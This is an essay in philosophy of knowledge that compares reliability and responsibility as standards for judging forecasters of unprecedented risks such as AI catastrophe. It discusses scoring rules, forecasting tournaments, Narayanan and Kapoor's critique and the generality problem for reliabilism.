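# Reliability and responsibility as standards for judging people who reason about unprecedented risks

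## Two ways to judge a reasoner

Philosophers who study knowledge and belief have developed two standards for judging how well someone reasons: reliability and responsibility. Reliability is the tendency of a method, person or group to reach true beliefs, or accurate probabilities, in a stated range of conditions. A person reasons responsibly if they look for the truth carefully and fairly and stay willing to accept correction. Virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain good belief through the qualities of the believer, has one school based on each standard.

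In everyday matters, the two standards seldom lead to different judgments for long. A doctor who examines her patients carefully will usually diagnose them correctly, and their later health shows whether she did. But someone who estimates the probability of an unprecedented event, such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), cannot point to earlier estimates of the same sort that turned out well. A critic then has to decide what else, if anything, supports the estimate.

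### Belief and justification

To believe something is to take it to be true. Belief also comes in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability, such as 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow. A belief is justified when someone holds it properly from the standpoint of seeking truth. A justified belief can still be false, as when a careful reader trusts a normally accurate timetable that contains a misprint.

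Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists think justification depends on what is within the thinker's own perspective, such as reasons she could find by reflection. Externalists let other facts count, especially whether her way of forming beliefs actually leads to the truth. In 1980, Laurence BonJour devised a case that separates the two camps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) includes it among the main objections to reliabilism. In the case, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having this power. One day he finds himself believing, out of nowhere, that the President is in New York. The belief is true and reliably formed, but BonJour thought it plainly unjustified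 because, from Norman's perspective, it is no better than a hunch.

BonJour's case threatens process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. Goldman (1979) reached this theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* by comparing ways of forming beliefs. People ordinarily call beliefs unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, and justified when they come from perception, memory or sound reasoning. Goldman proposed that the processes in the first group share a high rate of error, whereas those in the second mostly produce true beliefs. More reliable processes also produce better justified beliefs. A man who sees a mountain goat clearly at 30 yards has a better justified belief than a man who glimpses it far off, and people are more often wrong from far off.

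Goldman refined the reliability standard for reasoning, because even flawless reasoning can reach false conclusions when it starts from false premises. He called a process conditionally reliable if enough of its conclusions are true when its inputs are true. On his account, a conclusion is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the premises are justified. This matters for long arguments about the future, whose starting assumptions may have little support even if each step is valid.

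Two other features of Goldman's theory matter for people who judge new risks. A belief can be justified without the person knowing that it is, for example when she has forgotten the excellent evidence on which she formed it. Goldman also left open whether a process's "tendency" to produce truth means how often it actually produces true beliefs in the long run or how often it would in other realistic circumstances. He thought that ordinary speakers don't distinguish these because they assume that the success they have observed would continue in other circumstances. That assumption is easy to accept for perception, but with a method of predicting unprecedented events, there is no observed success to extend.

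### How the two schools of virtue epistemology arose

Modern virtue epistemology began with Ernest Sosa's 1980 paper "The Raft and the Pyramid". Sosa wanted to resolve a dispute between foundationalists, who hold that justified beliefs rest on a base of secure ones, and coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, he suggested that justification applies first to a person's stable abilities and then to the beliefs those abilities produce.

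Virtue reliabilism grew out of this proposal. It takes intellectual virtues to be stable abilities that reliably reach the truth, and good eyesight is the standard example. Someone with good eyesight who looks at a nearby tree in daylight will nearly always be right that it is a tree. She deserves credit for being right, as an archer does for hitting the target, even if she has never thought about her eyesight.

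Other philosophers adopted Sosa's talk of virtue but applied it to character. Axtell (1997), in *Recent Work on Virtue Epistemology*, traces this line through papers that John Heil and Hilary Kornblith published in 1983 to Lorraine Code's book *Epistemic Responsibility* (1987), which he describes as the first explicit version of virtue responsibilism. James Montmarquet and Linda Zagzebski developed the approach in the 1990s. For virtue responsibilists, the intellectual virtues are character traits of a good inquirer, such as thoroughness or open-mindedness. An open-minded juror who has begun to favour conviction still listens properly to the defence, and changes her mind if the defence is good. Open-mindedness takes practice and a motive, and people admire the juror for it in a way they don't admire her for her eyesight.

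The two schools have since moved closer together. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, observes that most virtue reliabilists now give character a part in producing knowledge, and argues that the two strands no longer differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* reports that some critics of the division see no need to choose, because good memory and intellectual humility both look like ways of being an excellent thinker. These critics are probably right about the word "virtue", but judging whether a particular person is reliable takes different evidence from judging whether she is responsible. The first requires knowing how often she is right, or something that stands in for it, and the second requires knowing how she went about her inquiry. One can have a good deal of the second kind of evidence and none of the first. How far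 the second kind then helps is partly an empirical matter, because responsibilists usually add that careful and fair-minded people get to the truth more often than others do.

### Beliefs, methods, people and communities

A judgement of either sort needs an object, and four candidates are easy to run together.

- A belief or credence: this forecaster's 0.6 for rain tomorrow.
- A method: the procedure that led to it, say averaging three weather models.
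- A person: the forecaster, with her abilities and habits across many questions.
- A community: the weather service, with its training, its data and its ways of settling disagreements.

A verdict on a person does not automatically apply to each of their beliefs. A man with dreadful judgement can read the time off an accurate clock, and his belief about the time is then as well founded as anyone's. An excellent forecaster can reason lazily on a given day. Process reliabilists argue against virtue reliabilists that a person's general tendency to be right about a subject does not settle whether a good process produced a particular belief.

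According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman later proposed that the justification of a group's belief depends on how well justified its members' beliefs are and how reliably the group combines them. A committee of careful people could therefore reach a poor collective view by always deferring to its chairman. Mediocre members can also reach a good collective view if their errors point in different directions and the group averages them.

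### Scoring probabilities

When outcomes are known, there are exact ways to compare credences with them. A track record is a set of past judgements and their outcomes. It is evidence of reliability, not reliability itself. Outcome feedback means learning whether one's earlier judgements were right. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes how the mathematics department at York produces both a track record and outcome feedback. During football tournaments, its members submit probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for every match.

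Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated over a year if it rained on 80% of the days for which she said 80%, on 30% of the days for which she said 30%, and so on for every number she used. A single day can't show whether she is calibrated. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days and she says 30% every morning, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone distinguish wet days from dry ones.

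A scoring rule grades each forecast by its distance from the outcome. The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. If *c* is the credence in an event, and *t* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

(*c* − *t*)²

so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is again better, but this score has no upper limit. Two forecasts of the same event show the difference:

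| Credence in the event | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Logarithmic, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

The confident forecaster does better under both rules when the event happens. When it does not, her Brier score is a little under three times the cautious forecaster's, and her logarithmic score is five times as large. If she had said 1.00, her Brier score would have been 1 and her logarithmic score infinite. The choice of rule therefore matters when someone has judged a disaster almost impossible.

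Both rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster's true credence is *p* and she announces *q*. By her own estimate, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best to announce her true credence. A similar calculation gives the same answer for the logarithmic score. Brier wanted this property because forecasters under earlier schemes could gain by "playing the system".

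Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored ten rain forecasts for ten occasions, three of which were wet. His version of the score adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale above. The forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and the gap measures the forecaster's skill in telling wet occasions from dry ones.

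Reliabilists can use scores like these to extend their theory from beliefs to credences, measuring a process's reliability by the average score of the credences it produces. Jeffrey Dunn and Weng Hong Tang have objected that under the Brier score a process that yields only middling credences can never count as highly reliable, even where middling credences are the right ones. For example, a person who sees a vague shape in the dusk that may be a horse perhaps ought to have a credence of 0.6 that it is one. Calibration avoids this problem, but Goldman objects that someone 70% of whose opinions are true could become perfectly calibrated by giving each of them a credence of 0.7, with no good reason for most of those credences. All of these proposals require a supply of cases on which to assess the process.

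### Unprecedented risks, and two reasoners

An unprecedented risk is a possible harm of a kind that has never occurred, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Such a harm is not necessarily improbable. Nuclear weapons are the usual historical example. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues, 2014) notes that the first atomic bomb was a thousand times more destructive than other weapons, and that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki came only six years after Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt. In 1939, an adviser who wanted to estimate the probability of a nuclear war had no earlier nuclear periods to consult.

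He could have consulted a different list, such as one of wars or new weapons. Statisticians call the set of past cases used to estimate a probability a reference class, and with an unprecedented risk the choice of class may largely determine the estimate. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, say that the risks of new technologies have historically been small compared with their benefits, but treat unprecedented risks as potential exceptions. Someone who classes AI with new technologies in general therefore starts from a reassuring record, but has hardly any record to start from if they class it with the exceptions.

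Two invented people can help test the standards. Ana has an excellent scored record on political questions such as elections, treaties and changes of government. She has spent one afternoon reading about AI and puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.5%. Ben has studied AI risk for five years with evident care, but he has no scored record on any subject. He puts the probability at 15%. Both are answering the same question, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline.

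A reliabilist will ask whether Ana's accuracy about elections carries over to AI, where she has no track record, and whether there is any evidence of how accurate Ben is. A responsibilist will ask how each of them inquired. Ana's single afternoon seems too little, though she may have been careful to account for how little she had read. Ben's five years seem impressive unless he spent them reading only one side.

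Every later judgment of Ana and Ben must still hold if their estimates are swapped, so that Ana's afternoon led her to 15% and Ben's five years led him to 0.5%. Anyone who trusted Ana's low figure because of her record must trust her just as much when she gives the high one, and anyone impressed by Ben's care must remain impressed when it leads him to a reassuring figure. Without this rule, readers who think the danger is small can too easily decide that track records matter, and frightened readers that long study matters, because those standards support what they already believe. One figure may still be more plausible than the other, since evidence about AI may favour it. Events could also expose an error in one figure more easily than in the other, and a judgment can take this into account if it makes the same allowance for whoever holds that figure.

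## What a track record can show about a rare catastrophe

Ana's scores on elections and treaties are the only measured evidence about either reasoner. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that scores of this kind can't show whether to trust an estimate like hers. They write about existential risk from AI, by which they mostly mean human extinction. They see three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. She could point to how often similar events have happened, or derive the probability from a model they both accept. If she has neither, she can only ask the sceptic to trust her judgment because it has been good before.

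Asteroids show how well the first two ways can work. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, which no one has seen. They use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. Neither step depends on the astronomer's record as a forecaster. An AI catastrophe depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable model for those. That leaves the forecaster's record, and they see three obstacles to using it: the lack of a reference class, the low probability of the event and the long wait for an outcome. Extinction adds a fourth, because no one would survive to check the forecast.

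### Which past forecasts count

Anyone judging Ana by her record has to decide which of her past forecasts resemble the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe her, and they think AI extinction is just as remote from anything a forecaster has been scored on. But a listener could think the forecaster's skill carries over to some extent and still reject the announcement, because even a strong record can't outweigh so small a starting probability.

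Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research popularized forecasting tournaments, has argued that events that seem unique can usually be compared with others. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, though they concede that similarity is a matter of degree.

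Their concession counts against the stronger claim, made in the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, that superb calibration on elections "tells us nothing" about a forecaster's figure for an unprecedented event. The essay relies on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that anyone who assigns a probability to a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is. That is a good reason to discount Ana's record, but not to ignore it, because part of the risk from AI is political. That part depends, for example, on whether governments would act after a serious accident and whether rival states would keep an agreement to slow down. Ana has been scored on questions much like these, though not on whether engineers can control a system more capable than themselves.

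### Long waits and missing scorers

Forecasters earn most of their scores on questions that resolve within a year or two. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for a record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He reports in *How feasible is long range forecasting* that he could learn little from past exercises, because the forecasts were too vague, seldom included probabilities and often concerned things that are hard to check. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compares short-term and long-term accuracy on public forecasting sites, but finds too many confounding factors for a confident conclusion.

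Long-range forecasts can be scored if someone waits long enough. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose variables that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders, even though both are slow-moving political subjects.

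Researchers have tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. If evidence is scarce and everyone has seen last year's median, the easiest way to predict the others' forecasts is to repeat that median.

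Waiting doesn't help with extinction either. Suppose Ana and Ben had given their 0.5% and 15% for human extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, Ana gave 99.5% to what happened and Ben gave 85%, which favours her figure by 0.995/0.85, or about 1.17 to 1. It would take survival through about 19 independent periods like this to favour her figure by 20 to 1. Extinction would favour Ben's by 30 to 1, but no one would be alive to score the forecasts. Whenever someone can score them, the lower figure will look better, whether Ana gave it or Ben did. Survival so far is therefore very weak evidence that people with low estimates are better judges. Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors don't have this problem, because people can score them whether or not the catastrophe happens.

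The Cosmos Institute's essay makes the related complaint that no outcome could show a 30% estimate of AI doom to be wrong. The same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain. The number of forecasts needed for a fair test depends on the size of the probability.

### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical argument is about tail risks, which are risks of very low probability. Suppose that forecaster A puts AI extinction at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better overall score. A may be better only at everyday questions and still overestimate every tail risk ten-thousandfold. They argue that no scoring rule penalises this overestimation enough, and they offer a thought experiment to show why.

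In the essay's example, forecasters F and G answer two different sets of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know all of these probabilities, an assumption the essay calls highly optimistic. F always announces the true probability, and G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. By the essay's estimate, each must answer on the order of a hundred million questions before F has a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and a trillion for the Brier score. The essay concludes that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "empirically undetectable".

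A footnote gives the reasoning. If *ε* is G's floor, here 0.01, the required number grows as 1/*ε*⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score. The footnote leaves out the constants. The arithmetic that follows, which is not Narayanan and Kapoor's, restores them and then has F and G answer the same questions.

F and G differ only when the true probability *p* is below *ε*. On such a question, G's Brier score is worse than F's by (*ε* − *p*)² on average. Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which the two agree, F's advantage is *ε*³/3. Under the logarithmic rule, G's average loss on such a question is

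*p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*)]

and F's advantage over all questions comes to about *ε*²/4.

Luck makes these small advantages hard to see. From one question to the next, a forecaster's logarithmic score has a variance of 0.25 and her Brier score a variance of about 0.039. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, her average advantage *D* must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages. The number of questions is then

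*N* = 1.645² × *V* / *D*²

where *V* is the variance of the difference between F's score on one question and G's score on one question. When they answer separate sets, *V* is twice the variance of a single score. When they answer the same set, they get identical scores on 99% of the questions and most of the luck cancels out. *V* falls to about 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and 0.0000000033 for the Brier score.

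| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question (*D*) | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Questions each, separate sets | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Questions, same set | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| Same set, corrected for small numbers | about 140,000 | about 100,000 |

The last row corrects an approximation in the formula, which assumes that luck follows a bell curve. Among 100,000 questions, only about five of the events with probabilities below 1% would happen, and a bell curve describes such small counts badly.

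The essay's numbers are therefore so large mainly because the question sets are separate. Even 140,000 questions is far more than anyone will answer, but only about 1,400 of them concern events with a probability below 1%, and the rest don't help distinguish F from G. An organiser who asked only about these unlikely events could tell F and G apart with about 1,400 questions.

G's error is also small. The true probabilities below her floor average 0.5%, so her 1% is typically about twice as high as it should be. Forecaster A says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, an error that is much easier to detect. If 1% were right for each of 300 independent events, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 such forecasts with no such events would be evidence that A's probabilities were too high.

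So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the case when they call this kind of error undetectable, though it does become much harder to detect as probabilities shrink. It takes about 3,000 uneventful cases to cast the same doubt on a forecaster who says 0.1%, and about three million for one who says one in a million. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 warning from Tetlock and the risk theorist Nassim Taleb that no one had worked out how to test probabilities below 1% in a tournament, and that no one would live long enough to see such a tournament finish.

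The cases must also be independent. Three hundred questions about what AI will do by December could all turn out the same way for a single reason. If the 300 remote dangers were instead coups and border wars, they would show that A exaggerates remote political dangers, but not whether she exaggerates this one. The lack of similar cases is a more serious obstacle than the arithmetic of small probabilities.

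The essay also argues that scoring pushes estimates upwards. Because the logarithmic penalty for a mistaken 0% is infinite, someone unsure of her figure supposedly does best to choose the higher end of her range. In another footnote, the essay says, more accurately, that she does best to report the mean. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the true figure is one in a million or 2%. The mean is about 1%. That is the right credence for her to have, though it may look inflated beside one in a million, because she thinks there is an even chance that the probability is 2%.

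### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier short-range tournaments, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before settling their estimates. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about later dates.

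The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. The experts also disagreed with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of them gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when events are less likely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

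That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that someone who expects dangerous AI around 2060 has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. The same people also expected other participants to give higher long-range estimates of AI risk than those participants actually gave. They were certainly wrong about this, because the organisers had the other estimates. But a person can misjudge her colleagues' opinions without misjudging AI.

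By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), by the tournament's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in green technology.

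On AI, the superforecasters did worse. The Institute looked at four outcomes, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
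| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities in each column favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 was likely to miss all four. If the outcomes amount to a single surprise, it is fairer to compare the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, which favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. The true ratio is probably much nearer 2.5 to 1 than 65 to 1.

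### Whether skill on near questions carries over

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophes, partly because many of the forecasters had track records. This assumes that people who are good at near-term questions are also better than others at long-term ones. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends a narrower version of this assumption. It argues that people have less reason to trust someone who dismisses AI as hype if the pace of AI progress has repeatedly surprised her, and that a group that is repeatedly right about the pace probably understands something about what drives it.

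The Forecasting Research Institute used the tournament to check whether participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. The correlations between short-range accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So people can't defend either a low or a high estimate of AI risk by saying that the most accurate participants shared it.

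This doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. If weaker forecasters erred in both directions, their median could match that of the best forecasters even though their individual estimates were further from the truth. The better test would be whether the most accurate people's estimates lay closer together, and the correlations don't show whether they did. The participants had also already been selected for skill or expertise, and 38 questions are not many for ranking them. Above all, no one knows the right answers to the long-range questions, so the comparison can show which opinions accurate people hold but not whether those opinions are accurate.

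Two other results are more direct evidence against relying on a general record. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on short-range political and economic questions, and on the tournament's subjects they were no more accurate overall than the experts. Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly.

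A forecaster who always predicts no change can earn an excellent score for years, but gives every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero. A good record on questions where change is rare may therefore reflect either insight or a habit of expecting little to happen, and we could tell which only when something new happened. Ana's record on treaties and changes of government is open to the same doubt. It would be worth checking how she did when a government fell unexpectedly.

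Records on AI itself should be more informative, and the two sides disagree less about this than their exchange suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill in predicting AI milestones is evidence of how well someone will predict later ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, because no one can be calibrated directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It also describes extending these methods to distant questions as an open problem.

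Milestones must be chosen carefully, because a question precise enough to score may not measure what people wanted to know. Over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together put the probability of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the forecast on that definition but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers.

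A person can also predict every milestone correctly and still misjudge the danger. An estimate of AI extinction combines a view of how soon powerful AI will arrive with a view of what would happen then, and benchmarks test only the first. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times after it, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do, which none of the 38 questions tested.

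For Ana, all this suggests a partial discount. Let *t* be the chance that her skill carries over to AI catastrophe, and let *b* be the probability that someone would give to the catastrophe without hearing from her. If that person would adopt Ana's figure when her skill carries over and keep *b* when it does not, their new estimate is

*t* × 0.5% + (1 − *t*) × *b*

With *t* at 0.3 and *b* at 5%, this gives 3.65%. If Ana had said 15%, it would give 8%. The person must use the same *t* in both cases and get *b* from somewhere other than Ana's record. A few dozen good forecasts about next year's AI systems would be a reason to raise *t*, but a weaker one if the questions were all about benchmarks rather than accidents or loss of control.

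## What reliability means for a method that has never been scored

Ben has no track record, but that doesn't show that he is an unreliable judge of AI risk or that his 15% is unjustified. Reliabilism is a theory of what makes a belief justified, and it doesn't require anyone to know that the belief meets the standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong, who held a similar view about knowledge, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. A new thermometer may be accurate before anyone has checked it. Ben's way of judging AI risk may likewise be reliable even though nobody has scored it, and if it is, a process reliabilist has to count his estimate as justified.

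Reliabilism implies only that Ben's estimate is justified if his method is reliable. A reader deciding whether to trust him needs to know whether it is. To assure that reader, Ben would need a justified belief that his method is reliable, and by reliabilist standards that belief must also come from a reliable process, such as comparing earlier estimates with outcomes.

He also can't use the method to show that it is reliable. Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. She sees that it reads "full", believes the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this often enough, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If it is, then every step she took was reliable too, but she hasn't tested the gauge, because she never looked in the tank. One diagnosis is that no result of her investigation could have counted against the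 gauge. Ben would repeat her mistake if he picked out the well-informed experts by how close their estimates were to 15%, and then took his agreement with them as a sign that he reasons well. A sceptic who identifies sensible experts by their low estimates makes the same mistake.

### Three readings of reliability

Goldman left open whether reliability means success in actual use or success in possible repeated use. A third reading is success in situations close to the actual one. Eyesight is about equally reliable on all three readings, but a method used only once can be completely reliable on one reading and completely unreliable on another.

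Goldman noticed that if only actual use counts, a method used once is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Sosa argues in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* that if processes with a single output count, every true belief comes from some reliable process and is therefore justified. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether AI would cause a catastrophe would then have a justified belief if the coin was right. So a reliabilist who wants to assess Ben has to consider more than the actual use of his method.

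It is better to read reliability as what philosophers call a propensity, the tendency a method would show if it were used repeatedly. A coin that is tossed once and then melted down lands heads either always or never, but it still had an even chance. A method used once can have a tendency in the same sense. But we must then say in what circumstances to imagine the repetitions. William Alston's answer is a wide range of situations of the sort that we typically encounter. Conee and Feldman (1998) adopt this answer for the sake of argument in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, though they wonder in a note whether perception during space travel would count as typical. The question matters for unprecedented risks. New things make up so little of what people typically encounter that a way of reasoning could pass Alston's test easily and still fail whenever something new happens.

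Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, reports that reliabilists most commonly judge a method by how it does in nearby possible worlds, roughly the ways things could easily have gone, though some look instead at conditions that are normal for the believer's faculties. Nearby worlds can give a method used only once a definite success rate, but some facts hardly vary between them. Suppose that very capable AI is hard to control, and would have been just as hard if history had gone slightly differently. A woman who believes this only because she saw it in a film will be right in every nearby world. If control is in fact easy, so will a man who believes it is easy out of wishful thinking. Neither belief deserves to count as reliably formed.

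The natural way to judge a method that has never been scored on unprecedented risks is to check how it does on other questions. Films and wishful thinking, for example, mislead people about many things. But this check requires grouping a belief with others formed in the same way, and there are many ways to group them.

### The generality problem

Conee and Feldman illustrate the difficulty with an easy case. Smith, who knows her trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, and only a repeatable type of process can have a success rate. Her process belongs to countless types. Forming a belief by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more reliable. Because window glass is solid, her process also counts as identifying a tree's species from behind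 a solid obstruction, which usually fails. A reliabilist can't say whether Smith's belief is justified until someone chooses a type.

This is the generality problem. Conee and Feldman require any solution to follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts and stay true to reliabilism. A theorist who sorted all processes into "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence" would get plausible verdicts, but evidence rather than reliability would determine them. Without a principle, they argue, reliabilism is as empty as the claim that a horse wins races by being "the suitable type" of horse. They look for a principle in common sense, in science and in the context of conversation, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak".

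Ben's reasoning fits at least three descriptions:

- **Long-range technology forecasting.** No one knows the success rate, because most old forecasts were too vague to score.
- **A specialist's judgment about his own field.** The long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists only sometimes beat generalists.
- **A many-step argument to a novel conclusion.** If an argument has six steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are right is only 53%.

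All three descriptions are true. Ben's critics will prefer to call him a technology forecaster or the author of a long argument, and his admirers will call him a specialist. Richard Feldman pointed out in 1985 that people can decide intuitively whether a belief is justified and then describe the process so that the theory fits their verdict. The rule about swapping the estimates prevents some of this, because a reader who calls Ben a specialist when he gives 15% must still call him one if the same five years lead him to 0.5%.

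The complaint that long arguments often fail applies to someone who draws a firm conclusion from six uncertain steps. But Ben may have reached 15% by giving each of his six steps a probability of about 73% (0.73⁶ ≈ 0.15). In that case, a critic who lowers his figure because the argument is long counts the same doubt twice.

The generality problem resembles the difficulty of finding a reference class for an AI catastrophe, except that we have to group pieces of reasoning instead of events. Two people could agree that AI belongs in the same class as nuclear weapons and still disagree about whether Ben reasons like a specialist or a speculator.

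### Whether the replies help in a novel case

Juan Comesaña argues that reliabilists are in no worse a position than their rivals. Nearly everyone thinks that a justified belief must be based on good reasons, not merely accompanied by them, and on his view any attempt to explain "based on" runs into the generality problem too. On his own theory, the relevant type is always "producing a belief that *p* on the basis of evidence *e*". Matheson (2015) replies in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* that this doesn't solve the problem, and that theories based on evidence alone face no parallel problem. Whoever is right, Comesaña's type is of little use in judging Ben, because we would have to ask how often AI catastrophe would follow when someone has exactly Ben's evidence, which is close to the question Ben spent five years trying to answer.

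James Beebe uses statistics to choose the type. He starts with the broadest class of beliefs produced by the same information-processing procedure and divides it wherever doing so changes the success rate. For Smith, we would separate near trees from distant ones but ignore the colour of her socks. The relevant type is the broadest class containing her belief whose success rate no further division would change. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that this either fails to pick out a single type or makes reliability the same as truth, presumably because one can keep dividing until a class contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Ben's case is also difficult in practice, because to know where to divide we would need to know whether expertise, distance in time and length of argument affect success on questions like his, and no one has the outcomes needed to find out.

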